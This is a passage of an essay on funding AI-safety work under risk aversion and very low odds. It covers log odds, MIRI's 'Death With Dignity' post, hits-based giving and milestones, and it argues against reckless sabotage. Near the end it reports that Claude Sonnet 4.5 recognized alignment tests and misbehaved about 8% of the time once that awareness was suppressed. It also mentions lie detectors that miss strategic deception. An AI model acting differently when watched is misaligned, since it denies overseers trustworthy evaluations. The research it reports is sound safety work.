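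Even this definition causes problems when people are averse to making no difference. In one of the paper's examples, a fair coin determines how good the world will be. One payoff includes a small bonus, set here at 4.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 24 |

Suppose that, without intervention, the world's value will be 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way, while option B adds nothing on heads and 24 on tails. A risk-averse chooser who weights probabilities by r(p) = p² and considers only the difference made values B at 6, and so prefers A. But under A the world's value is equally likely to be 10 or 20, while under B it is equally likely to be 10 or 24. B stochastically dominates A, so anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B.

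*Better difference-making views* suggests repairs, including comparing options without regard to which state of the world produces which outcome. If we compare each option's worst outcome with the worst outcome of doing nothing, and its best with the best, A adds 10 and 10 while B adds 10 and 14, so the chooser prefers B. This repair wouldn't help the $1 million project, because its effect would still be a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone. The post also considers dropping inaction as the baseline, but warns that most ways of doing this could favour risky bets even more than expected value does.

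### How a group can choose what everyone thinks worse

The other objection concerns people acting together. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives for certain but does a small amount of harm. Each risky project saves either four lives or none. If both donors choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed.

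Suppose the harm is as bad as losing half a life. Each safe project is then worth 1.5 lives, while a risky one is worth only 1 under r(p) = p². Both donors choose safe projects and together do three lives' worth of good. If both had chosen risky projects, they would have saved four lives for certain. Both can see this in advance, but each is afraid that their own project will be the one that fails.

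The loss can be enormous in a larger group. Suppose 10,000 funders have $1 million each, and exactly one of 10,000 research approaches, though nobody knows which, will prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone. A funder who applies r(p) = p² to their own effect values a one-in-10,000 chance of saving 8.2 billion people at 82 lives, so they buy malaria nets that would save 182 instead. If all the funders do this, they save 1.8 million people from malaria, but the catastrophe still happens. If each had backed a different approach, they would certainly have prevented it.

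Aversion to unknown probabilities can have the same effect. In another of the paper's cases, two people each choose one of two urns and bet on the color of the ball drawn from it, one on black and the other on red. A winning bet saves ten lives if the urn is known to be half black and half red, and slightly more if the mix is unknown. If both bet on the unknown urn, one of them is sure to win and save the larger number. But if both dislike unknown odds, they choose the half-and-half urn, and together they are certain to save fewer lives.

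Well-meaning groups can also fail for other reasons, such as mistaken beliefs about what other members will do. Greaves and colleagues say that Rio and Renzo fail only because of what they want as donors. They admit that people who care only about the world can also do worse than necessary if some are more risk-averse than others. Those people could solve the problem by agreeing on how much risk to accept. Rio and Renzo could solve theirs by caring about what they achieve together, but it is then hard to say why the group should include only the two of them. If it includes everyone, they are close to simply caring about the world.

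Greaves and colleagues think it makes little sense to seek meaning through benevolence by following preferences that conflict with benevolence, but they don't say that wanting to make a difference is always wrong. A funder may still value personal impact for its own sake, but should accept that this can mean doing less good.

### Could risk aversion count against humanity's survival?

Caring about the world also raises a difficulty, because a longer future might be terrible. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, addresses people who think protecting the long-run future is the most urgent priority. He considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy life.

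| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to one charity lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 and raises the probabilities of the other three outcomes in proportion. This adds about a billion happy years in expectation. A donation to another charity, which works for a painless end to humanity, does the reverse.

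Pettigrew finds that someone who uses Buchak's rule with r(p) = p¹·⁵, or a higher exponent, should prefer the charity that hastens extinction. The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but the rule cuts its weight to about one in 32 million and raises the miserable future's to about one in 6.7 million. Under these weights, anything that makes both futures more likely does more harm than good. With these numbers, the preference reverses at an exponent of about 1.4, which represents not much more caution than it takes to save the 400 people in the disease case.

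With an exponent of 1.6, the conclusion still holds if the happy future is worth eight times as much. But it depends heavily on the happy future being so unlikely. If the exponent is 1.5 and the miserable future stays 100 times less likely than the happy one, preventing extinction becomes the better choice once the happy future has more than about a one-in-10,000 chance. Pettigrew also finds that, at that exponent, the preference soon reverses if both charities spend some of their money on improving whatever future there is.

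Pettigrew then argues that donors who aren't risk-averse may have to reach the same conclusion. Suppose the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to risk a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a choice that could harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Buchak's principle is stricter, since it requires us to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk when we don't know someone's actual attitude. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far if the person is very unlikely to be that cautious. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) connected taking risks for another person with sharing benefits and burdens among several people.

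*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* objects that our choices affect who will exist in the future and what attitudes to risk they will have, so those attitudes are hard to use as a guide. It also argues that even a very risk-averse person might do better to reduce future dangers directly than to hasten extinction. Pettigrew's numbers support this. With an exponent of 1.5, lowering the probability of the miserable future by one in a trillion does more good than raising the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. AI safety work that makes lasting oppression less likely could therefore appeal to someone who accepts his whole argument, though work that only keeps humanity alive would be harder to defend. Pettigrew draws no final conclusion and hopes his argument won't change where anyone donates.

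### Comparing causes under different attitudes

Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) estimates how much these attitudes matter in practice. It compares generic projects to reduce existential risk with malaria nets, campaigns to free hens from cages, and other work. Its "conservative" risk-reduction projects are more likely to have an effect and less likely to backfire than its "risky" ones, but do less good in expectation. Its "near-term" effects last 100 to 1,000 years, and its "long-term" effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

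The table gives some of her scores. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000, and a score of −3 means at least that much harm. The units differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Averse to not preventing a catastrophe | Strongly averse to not lowering its probability | Averse to a bad world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, risky | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
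| Long-term, conservative | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Near-term, risky | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Near-term, conservative | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hen campaigns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Donors who are averse to a bad world still give long-term risk reduction the highest scores, unless they also strongly dislike unknown probabilities, which lowers the risky version's score to −4. Donors who want to be the reason a catastrophe didn't happen should avoid all four risk-reduction projects if they are even moderately risk averse. Rethink Priorities illustrates how little aversion this takes with a choice between saving ten people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000. Expected value favours the gamble if that chance is above 1%. Someone who insists on at least 3% would fund none of the four projects. If r is a power of p, the 3% threshold corresponds to an exponent of about 1.31,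 almost exactly the exponent at which someone would choose to save the 400 people in the disease case.

The negative scores come from the chance of doing harm. In the earlier case, the deception test has a three-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe and a two-in-a-million chance of causing one. At a 50% chance of survival, applying r(p) = p² to the world still makes the test worth about 8,200 lives. Applying it to the test's own effect gives almost no weight to the good outcome and doubles the weight of the bad one, which makes the test as bad as killing 32,800 people. Even the $1 million project would be worse than nothing if it had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe, and no real AI safety project could rule out a chance that small.

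The conservative projects' scores therefore depend on what a donor counts as making a difference. They stay high if lowering the probability of catastrophe counts, because the projects probably do lower it. Risk aversion can also change choices within a cause. Campaigning for road safety laws, with about a 24% chance of success, has roughly the same expected value as malaria nets, but it loses at least half its relative value under low to moderate aversion to having no effect.

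Many of the inputs are guesses, and the model leaves out diminishing returns. The review *Rethink’s CURVE Sequence* notes that the series containing Duffy's study set out to show what follows from alternatives to expected value, not to argue for them. Rethink Priorities has since launched a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, using models that include different attitudes to risk.

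## Comparing projects when overall success looks unlikely

Some researchers think humanity will probably not survive the arrival of AI more capable than people, whatever anyone funds. If they are right, even a project that greatly improves the odds of survival barely changes its probability. A funder comparing two such projects may see only two numbers that round to zero.

### Log odds and the logistic success curve

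The odds of survival are the probability of survival divided by the probability of catastrophe. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 0.1% chance is odds of 1 to 999. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log odds = log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))

Each doubling of the odds adds one bit to the log odds, measured in base 2. The logistic success curve plots the probability of success against the log odds. It is S-shaped, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, so doubling the odds adds much more probability in the middle than at either end.

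| Chance of survival | Log odds in bits | Chance after doubling the odds | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.6 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | −3.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Even the gain of 0.1 percentage points in the first row would save about 8 million lives in expectation. Saving that many with malaria nets would cost about $45 billion. But real projects are far too small to double the odds. A project that raises the odds of survival by a small fraction f raises a survival probability of p by about p(1 − p)f. If the $1 million project lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million when the chance of survival is 50%, it raises the odds by four in a million. When the chance of survival is 0.1%, the same proportional rise in the odds adds only one in 250 million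 to the probability of survival. The project would then save about 33 lives in expectation, fewer than the 182 that nets would save for the same money.

The comparison with nets is less clear if the catastrophe would also kill the rescued children. If the catastrophe comes in ten years, nets give 182 children a total of about 1,800 extra years of life. If the people the project might save would otherwise lose 40 years each, the project adds about 1,300 years in expectation. Counting future generations would make the project the better option again.

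All this assumes that a project raises the odds by the same fraction wherever humanity stands on the curve. One commenter on LessWrong gave a model in which this is true. In the model, alignment succeeds if the quality of research passes an unknown threshold. The quality researchers will reach follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly thick tails), and extra work shifts that distribution up. Each unit of work therefore adds the same log odds, however far away the threshold is. If the distribution is normal instead, a small amount of extra work adds about twice as much log odds when the chance of success is 0.1% as when it is 50%, though it still adds far less probability.

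### "Death With Dignity"

In *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, posted on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was so far down the logistic success curve that doubling its chance of survival would only take it from "0% to 0%". He proposed that people stop aiming to save the world, which they would probably fail to do, and instead aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity in log odds of survival, so a project that doubled the odds would earn one bit of dignity even if survival remained very unlikely.

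A colleague at MIRI explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that the only joking parts of the post were its title and a closing answer that pretended the whole post was a joke. The colleague took the 0% to mean a chance so low that it was hard to say how low, but would have been astonished if Yudkowsky had meant one in a billion.

The first reason for the proposal was to keep people motivated. People who care only whether humanity survives may give up when nothing they do makes survival likely, but they can still raise the log odds of survival. One reader also thought that when the chance of survival looks like zero under either of two plans, people are better at telling which plan is more dignified than which is less likely to end in extinction.

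The second reason was to discourage wishful planning. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* compares two ways of staying motivated. People can persuade themselves that a plan will probably work, or they can change their goal from survival to improving the log odds of survival. The summary favours changing the goal, because a false belief distorts other beliefs and leads to bad predictions about AI. It concedes that pursuing the new goal may sometimes lead to the wrong action too.

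Readers disagreed about whether the post would motivate anyone. One said it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they could no longer leave the problem to the experts. Others found it depressing and expected it to drive people away. These comments can't show which effect was larger, because people who gave up would be less likely to comment.

### What log odds make easier to agree on

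A commenter who rejected most of the post's factual claims still liked its use of log odds to measure progress. The commenter put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and took Yudkowsky's figure to be 99%. A spectacular research success might cut the first figure to 10% and the second to 98%. The commenter would then say that the risk had halved, while Yudkowsky would say that it had fallen by about 1%. They would nearly agree in log odds, since the success raises the log odds of avoiding catastrophe by about 1.2 bits for the commenter and 1.0 for Yudkowsky.

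Another reader compared alignment to opening a combination lock without knowing how many dials it has. Learning the first digit provides 3.3 bits of information whether there are three dials or ten. But for someone who gets one guess, the digit's usefulness depends on the number of dials. With three dials, it raises the chance of opening the lock from one in 1,000 to one in 100. With ten, it raises the chance from one in 10 billion to one in a billion, an increase 10 million times smaller.

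Log odds therefore help people compare safety projects without first agreeing on how likely humanity is to survive, but they don't help a funder choose between a safety project and something else. In the research example, the same success raises humanity's chance of survival by ten percentage points in one person's estimate and by one point in the other's, so the first person might pay ten times as much for it.

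Another commenter gave a more extreme case, in which hard work would quintuple humanity's chance of survival from 1 in 10^(10^100). The commenter thought this would obviously not be worth the effort, but it adds 2.3 bits, more than the spectacular research success does.

### When better log odds mean worse odds

If a funder knows what probability of survival each plan would produce, maximizing log odds and maximizing probability give the same ranking, because log odds rise whenever probability does. The rankings can differ when the funder is uncertain about those probabilities.

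One commenter compared a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a plan equally likely to give a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The second plan gives humanity a 0.55% chance overall, but its log odds average −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the flat 0.5%. Someone who maximizes average log odds would therefore choose the flat 0.5%, even though it is more likely to end in extinction.

The same person might also refuse useful information. While nobody knows whether 1% or 0.1% is right, the chance of survival is 0.55% and the log odds are −7.5. Suppose a test would show which is right, and learning that it was 1% would let researchers improve their plan and raise the chance to 1.2%. Running the test raises the overall chance to 0.65%, but the average log odds fall to −8.2, because the drop to 0.1% lowers the log odds by more bits than the rise to 1.2% raises them. Above 50% the error reverses, so an even chance of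 99% or 99.9% has higher average log odds than a known 99.5% chance, although it gives a lower overall chance of survival.

Yudkowsky replied that log odds were meant to guide short-term choices, and that the long-term goal was still the probability of survival. He compared this to a gambler who expects to make many more bets. Staking everything on a 51% chance of doubling the money gives higher expected winnings on each bet than staking a fraction of it, but a gambler who does this ten times has only about a one-in-800 chance of avoiding ruin. Staking a fraction each time works better over a long series. He argued that people near the bottom of the curve should similarly collect improvements that build on one another until they reach the steep part.

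The arithmetic supports him if enough improvements follow. Doubling the odds of survival ten times raises the chance from 0.1% to 50.6%. The first doubling adds 0.1 percentage points and the last adds 16.7, but the last would have added only 0.1 points without the other nine, so each deserves the same credit if all ten happen.

The commenter answered that anyone who expected a series of gains should already give survival a high probability. Someone who is sure that odds now at 0.1% will double ten times should put survival at 50.6% today. Yudkowsky had predicted only a handful of projects worth a few bits, or doublings of the odds, between them, followed by more bad news and then extinction. Humanity would then never reach the range where a doubling adds many percentage points, and each one would be worth only a fraction of a point. Log odds are still a convenient way to record progress,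 but a funder has to convert them back into probability to know what that progress is worth.

### Worlds where the outcome is close

The curve also affects which projects a funder should choose, since a low overall chance of survival can combine very different possibilities. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 90% chance that alignment is extremely hard, in which case the chance of survival is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is easier, in which case the chance is 50%. The overall chance of survival is then about 5.1%. One project would double the odds of survival only if alignment is extremely hard, and another would double them only if it is easier.

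| | Chance that the project is relevant | Points added if it is | Expected points added | Average bits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project for the hard world | 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Project for the close world | 10% | 16.7 | 1.67 | 0.1 |

The second project is one-ninth as likely to be relevant, but it adds more than 18 times as much to the overall chance of survival. It therefore has the higher expected value unless the funder gives the close world less than about a 0.6% chance. The first project does better on average log odds, by nine to one.

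Pessimists at MIRI have tended to want research that would help in the situation they consider most likely, even if it will probably fail. Maximizing expected value can instead mean almost ignoring that situation, because nothing anyone does there makes much difference. This assumes that both projects have similar effects on the odds. If the first project multiplied the odds in the hard world by 20 and the second raised them by only a tenth in the close world, the first would be better.

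### Comfortable improbabilities

Planning for a close world can easily turn into assuming that it is the real one. Yudkowsky warned in his post against adopting a convenient assumption and defending it by saying that if it is false, everyone is dead anyway. The argument for the second project sounds similar, but it uses the table's 10% chance of a close world rather than assuming one. A funder who assumed a close world would value the second project at 16.7 percentage points, ten times the correct value, and might abandon other work that depends on the remaining 90%.

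The error grows with each assumption. Suppose a plan would double the odds of survival, raising the chance from 50% to about 67%, but only if three independent assumptions hold, each with a 10% chance. All three hold in one case out of 1,000, so the plan adds about 0.017 percentage points overall. If survival has a 0.1% chance in all the other cases, a project that doubles the odds there adds about 0.1 points, six times as much. With only two assumptions, the first plan would still be better. One reader recalled Yudkowsky saying that people can make this kind of assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, though the right number depends on how unlikely the assumptions are.

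Yudkowsky expected that if humanity survived, it would be because something turned out better than he predicted, but he objected to choosing that lucky break in advance. In a 2021 discussion, he said he would like a group of trustworthy people who could run large machine learning projects without publishing them, since many kinds of good news might require such a group.

Preparing for several kinds of luck can easily be better than preparing for one. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive surprises, each with a 1% chance of happening, and any of them would make the chance of survival 50%. A project that doubles the odds of survival after one particular surprise adds 0.17 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. A general project that raises the odds by only a quarter after any of the ten adds 0.56.

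### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepts the goal of maximizing log odds but finds Yudkowsky's slogan demotivating, because "dying with dignity" usually means accepting death. His alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing safely, so they should look for an "out", such as a card that would win the game if drawn next, and play as though it will come. If one of the 40 cards left in the deck would win, playing this way gives a 2.5% chance of winning instead of almost none.

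Ladish says that playing to your outs may mean spending most of the time searching for them, such as new alignment methods, exceptional researchers or policies that would slow the race between AI developers, rather than picking a clever scheme and assuming it will work. He also distinguishes unlikely things that are comfortable to assume from those that have to go right in any successful plan. If survival requires three independent developments, each with a 10% chance, the overall chance is 0.1%. Raising one of them to 20% doubles the overall chance, even though the other two will probably fail.

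The distinction is useful, but people may disagree about what every successful plan requires. Someone who thinks governments could halt AI development for decades might not think alignment must be solved early.

In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one reader objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. A person who pursues the ways they can think of may destroy others without noticing. Suppose the one known way to survive has a 1% chance of working and the unknown ways have a combined 4% chance. A plan that raises the first to 2% but cuts the second to 2% lowers the overall chance of survival from 5% to 4%.

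Another reader added that one of the outs may be that things are less bad than they look, in which case an ordinary careful strategy is best. Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find and said he didn't know of any, but he was working on things that one might need. He worried more that people would stop looking for good plans, and mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail.

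### Why desperation does not justify drastic acts

When survival looks unlikely, expected value reasoning can make reckless acts look better than they are. If the chance of survival is only 0.1%, a reckless act can lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points but might raise it by much more. But the act may also harm people directly, and an expected value calculation has to count that harm. Even without direct harm, the argument for the act fails if the person making it might be wrong about how bad things are.

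The funder described earlier gives the hard world a 90% chance and the close world 10%. Suppose an act of sabotage would multiply the odds of survival by ten in the hard world, but halve them in the close world by discrediting people whom governments were about to heed. The hard world's gain would add 0.8 percentage points to humanity's overall chance of survival, while the close world's loss would subtract 1.67, causing about 70 million extra deaths in expectation. Even if we generously accept the saboteur's own estimate of a tenfold benefit, the sabotage would improve humanity's chances only if the close world had less than about a 5% chance.

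Estimates of very small changes in the odds of success deserve little trust. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought people should break ordinary moral rules if doing so improved the odds of survival by one in 100,000. Another replied, summarising Yudkowsky's view, that people often misjudge whether an act with such a small effect helps or harms. A reader of Ladish's post pointed out that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a slogan that inspires many good plans could still do harm by inspiring a few terrible ones. Ladish thought that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. But the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway still killed more than a dozen people.

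Yudkowsky himself argues that no unethical act available in real life would save the world, so people who abandon their ethics gain nothing by it. He applied this to raising money by lying about how much hope there is. If a real opportunity appeared later, people would have to work together on it, and they would have no reason to believe anyone who had misled them. The AI researcher Connor Leahy drew a similar lesson from the post, advising people not to trust a calculation that recommends something far outside normal behaviour, because an act that looks bad to many people probably is bad.

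None of this rules out ambitious public policy. Yudkowsky has called for an international ban that governments would be prepared to enforce by destroying a rogue data centre. Such a policy could increase the risk of war, and its supporters have to count that risk. But governments can debate the policy and announce the rules in advance, whereas a person who acts alone on a private estimate gives others no chance to find mistakes in it.

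### How Yudkowsky and Soares state the odds now

MIRI's researchers have never all agreed on the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. In a survey that a staff member ran in 2021, the five respondents gave 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. At those figures, doubling the odds of survival (the ratio of its probability to that of catastrophe) would raise the probability of survival by between 2 and 17 percentage points.

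In 2025 and 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares have mainly stated their public case as a conditional, the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lawfare's review called that thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The tone has remained bleak. Khan subtitled *Nate Soares*, an interview about the book, "we are doomed (probably)", and Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of a January 2026 panel, describes Yudkowsky as maintaining his position.

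The claim that humanity won't survive if anyone builds superhuman AI leaves room for survival if nobody does. MIRI hopes to prevent it from being built by campaigning for a worldwide halt. MIRI (2025) still described the competition to build superhuman AI as a "suicide race", but said its conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier.

The choice between policy and research then depends on the probability of a halt and the probability of surviving without one. Suppose a halt has a 5% chance of happening and would prevent the catastrophe, and humanity has a 1% chance of surviving without one. Doubling the odds of a halt adds about 4.5 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, while doubling the odds of surviving without one adds about 0.9. For someone who gives a halt only a 0.5% chance and survival without one a 10% chance, the same doublings add about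 0.4 and 8.1 points, so alignment research is the better bet.

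## Funding many long shots and judging them afterwards

A funder who backs many long shots has a better chance of seeing one succeed. Suppose a thousand projects each have a one-in-1,000 chance. If they are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. But if they all depend on the same assumption, they may all succeed or fail together, in which case funding a thousand gives the same 0.1% chance of success as funding one.

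### Why separate expected values don't add up

Most sets of projects fall in between. A thousand research projects might all depend, for example, on lessons from today's AI systems still applying to much more capable ones. In the table, every project has a one-in-1,000 chance of success overall, and any one success would save all 8.2 billion people alive.

| Chance that the shared assumption holds | Each project's chance if it holds | Chance of at least one success | Lives saved in expectation |
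|---|---|---|---|
| No shared assumption | 0.1% | 63% | 5.2 billion |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 820 million |
| 1% | 10% | 1% | 82 million |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 8.2 million |

Each project alone saves 8.2 million lives in expectation, so adding up a thousand projects gives 8.2 billion in every row. That total is too high even for the independent projects, because several may succeed and humanity needs saving from this catastrophe only once. In the last row, the total is a thousand times too high.

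Overlap also makes each further project worth less than the one before. If the assumption has a 1% chance of holding, the first project adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, and each later one adds 10% less than its predecessor. If every project costs $1 million, the 103rd is as likely to work as the first, but it adds less than the break-even probability of one in 45 million, so the money would save more lives if spent on malaria nets.

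For independent projects with very low odds, the possibility that more than one succeeds hardly matters. A thousand independent one-in-a-million projects have a 0.09995% chance of producing at least one success, almost exactly the 0.1% sum of their separate chances. The danger at those odds is that a funder pays ten teams to try essentially the same idea.

Adding up the projects' expected values can also give too low a total, because some projects are worth more together. The estimate for the deception test included a 25% chance that developers would use it. A campaign to make such tests compulsory might raise that chance to 50% and so double the test's value, but the campaign would achieve nothing if nobody built a test.

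A funder who maximizes expected value has reason to spread money to untried approaches because they overlap less with what others are already doing, so the next dollar may add more there. Wanting to avoid ending up with nothing is not itself a reason. Belonging to a promising set also doesn't make a weak project good. If two projects have the same price and a funder picks the one with a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference over the one with a three-in-a-million chance, the expected loss is 16,400 lives, whatever the rest of the set achieves.

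### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, adopted an approach in 2016 that it called hits-based giving. Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, wrote that it was open to funding work with more than a 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. He considered a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths exactly as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He also suspected that a few enormous successes account for most of the good philanthropy does.

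He gave three reasons for expecting risky grants to do well. First, philanthropists had backed some very successful long shots, including the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. Second, philanthropists don't need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public, so they can support ideas that governments and investors can't. Third, venture capitalists make money by accepting many failures for each big success.

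The historical examples are the weakest of these reasons. People remember the Green Revolution because it worked, and nobody has a list of the bold grants that failed. Karnofsky is right that one such success could make up for many failures, but a funder needs to know how many.

Hits-based giving also means dropping several ordinary safeguards. Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence, defer to experts, avoid controversy or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He admitted that this would make the organisation look overconfident and underinformed, and that it might be both. Many of its staff were friends with people they funded or consulted, and he thought excluding those people could mean missing some of the best projects.

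In place of the usual safeguards, he proposed others:

- Staff should study a field deeply, or build a relationship of trust with someone who has, so that they can see why an unpopular idea might be good.
- They should consider how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded, and how much damage it could do if it were misguided.
- They should find out what other funders are doing, since a grant may only replace money that would have come anyway, or back something that others rejected for good reasons.
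- They should disclose their relationships with applicants, look for the best arguments against a grant, and publish its main advantages and drawbacks.
- They should never use a project's importance to excuse deception or coercion.

These rules make it harder to fund a foolish project out of ignorance. They are less effective against a mistake shared by everyone in a small field, because the applicants, the grantmakers and the best-informed people may all have learned the subject from one another. For a funder with a thousand projects, such a mistake corresponds to the shared assumption in the table.

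### The record of risky funding

The forum post *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to count the successes among Open Philanthropy's grants and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. The count would be informative because the grants' odds of success are only moderately low. If each of 100 independent grants had a 10% chance of success, the funder should expect about ten hits and would have only about a one-in-500 chance of getting two or fewer. A count that low would be strong evidence that the grantmakers had been too optimistic.

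Better evidence comes from biology. In 2011, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The institute funds people rather than projects, commits for five years at a time and tolerates early failure. The government grants had shorter review cycles and required applicants to say in advance what they would deliver. The economists weighted the two groups to make them similar and compared how their work changed after the institute's appointments. The appointments raised scientists' output of papers by 39%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The appointed scientists also produced more flops, meaning papers cited less than any they had written before.

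Supporters of hits-based giving would hope to see that pattern. But the institute picked scientists with excellent records and gave them generous budgets, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. It also measured citations, which are only distantly related to lives saved. The study supports giving talented people time and freedom, but it doesn't show whether anyone can pick good projects at one-in-a-million odds, which are 100,000 times lower than the 10% in Karnofsky's example.

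### What one failure shows

At those odds, the final outcome is almost no evidence of whether the funder was right. A funder might consider two estimates of a project's chance equally likely to be right, one in a million and one in a billion. If the project fails, the funder's confidence in the higher estimate should drop from 50% to 49.999975%, because failure was nearly certain on either estimate. About 3 million independent projects would have to fail, at a cost of $3 trillion, before the lower estimate became 20 times as credible as the higher one.

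A funder should judge a decision to back a long shot by what people knew, or could have found out, at the time. If a game-show contestant takes a good gamble with a 10% chance of winning, losing doesn't make it a mistake, just as winning wouldn't justify a bad gamble. Humanity's survival wouldn't prove any one AI safety project right either, since the people behind projects that had no effect could claim some of the credit too.

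But a one-in-a-million chance is usually the product of several larger ones, and experience can correct our estimates of some of them. One is the 10% chance that the explanatory research team would find its method. A funder might start out thinking that 10% and 1% are equally likely to be the right figure. If 30 similar teams then all fail to find a method, the funder should conclude that the 10% figure has only about a 5% chance of being right.

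### Milestones and forecasts

A funder can learn more from a single project by asking for milestones. Suppose a sound approach has a 60% chance of passing its first test within a year, and a hopeless one has a 10% chance. A funder who initially thought the two equally likely should lower the chance that the approach is sound to 31% if the project misses the milestone, and raise it to 86% if it passes. Later successes can change the estimate far more. The deception test has a 2% chance of working in time. If it does, its estimated chance of making the difference rises from one in 100,000 to one in 2,000.

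A useful milestone has a date, a stated probability and a test that someone can apply. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an example from February of that year. The company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways to get past the safeguards on its AI models. Its goal was to build an internal method that would find at least as many serious jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons as all those outsiders combined. It set a target date of 1 January 2027, promised a report comparing the two sets of findings, and said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding. It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026.

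This is much easier to check than a promise to make AI safer, although the company judged its own success. "Moderate confidence" is also too vague to score. If a team gives each of 20 independent milestones a 30% chance, it should reach about six. If its forecasts were accurate, it would have less than a 1% chance of reaching only one or none, so a record that poor would reveal overconfidence in a way that a single missed milestone could not.

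The test also has to be one that bad work would fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular methods for explaining neural networks can also give plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. A team's convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence of success unless the same method fails to produce one for a random network.

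Researchers at Google DeepMind found that they had lost time by using the wrong measure of progress. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features people may be able to interpret. They mostly measured how accurately a few features could reconstruct the original activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that steady improvement on this measure taught them little about whether the features were useful. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it still considers them useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model.

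The team now recommends tying research to "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. It warns that these can also mislead. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model openly writes that it should lie would score well on an easy test but miss strategic deception.

Adoption by other people is another check on a project, especially when they had alternatives. Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model never misbehaved in the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because the model had become good at recognizing them. When researchers reduced this awareness by altering the model's internal activity, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Google DeepMind notes that the best method for reducing it came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that sparse autoencoders didn't beat this method despite the effort researchers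 had put into them. The case is evidence that work on models' internals can help with a real safety check, and that the most heavily funded technique was not the most useful one.

### Failures that teach something

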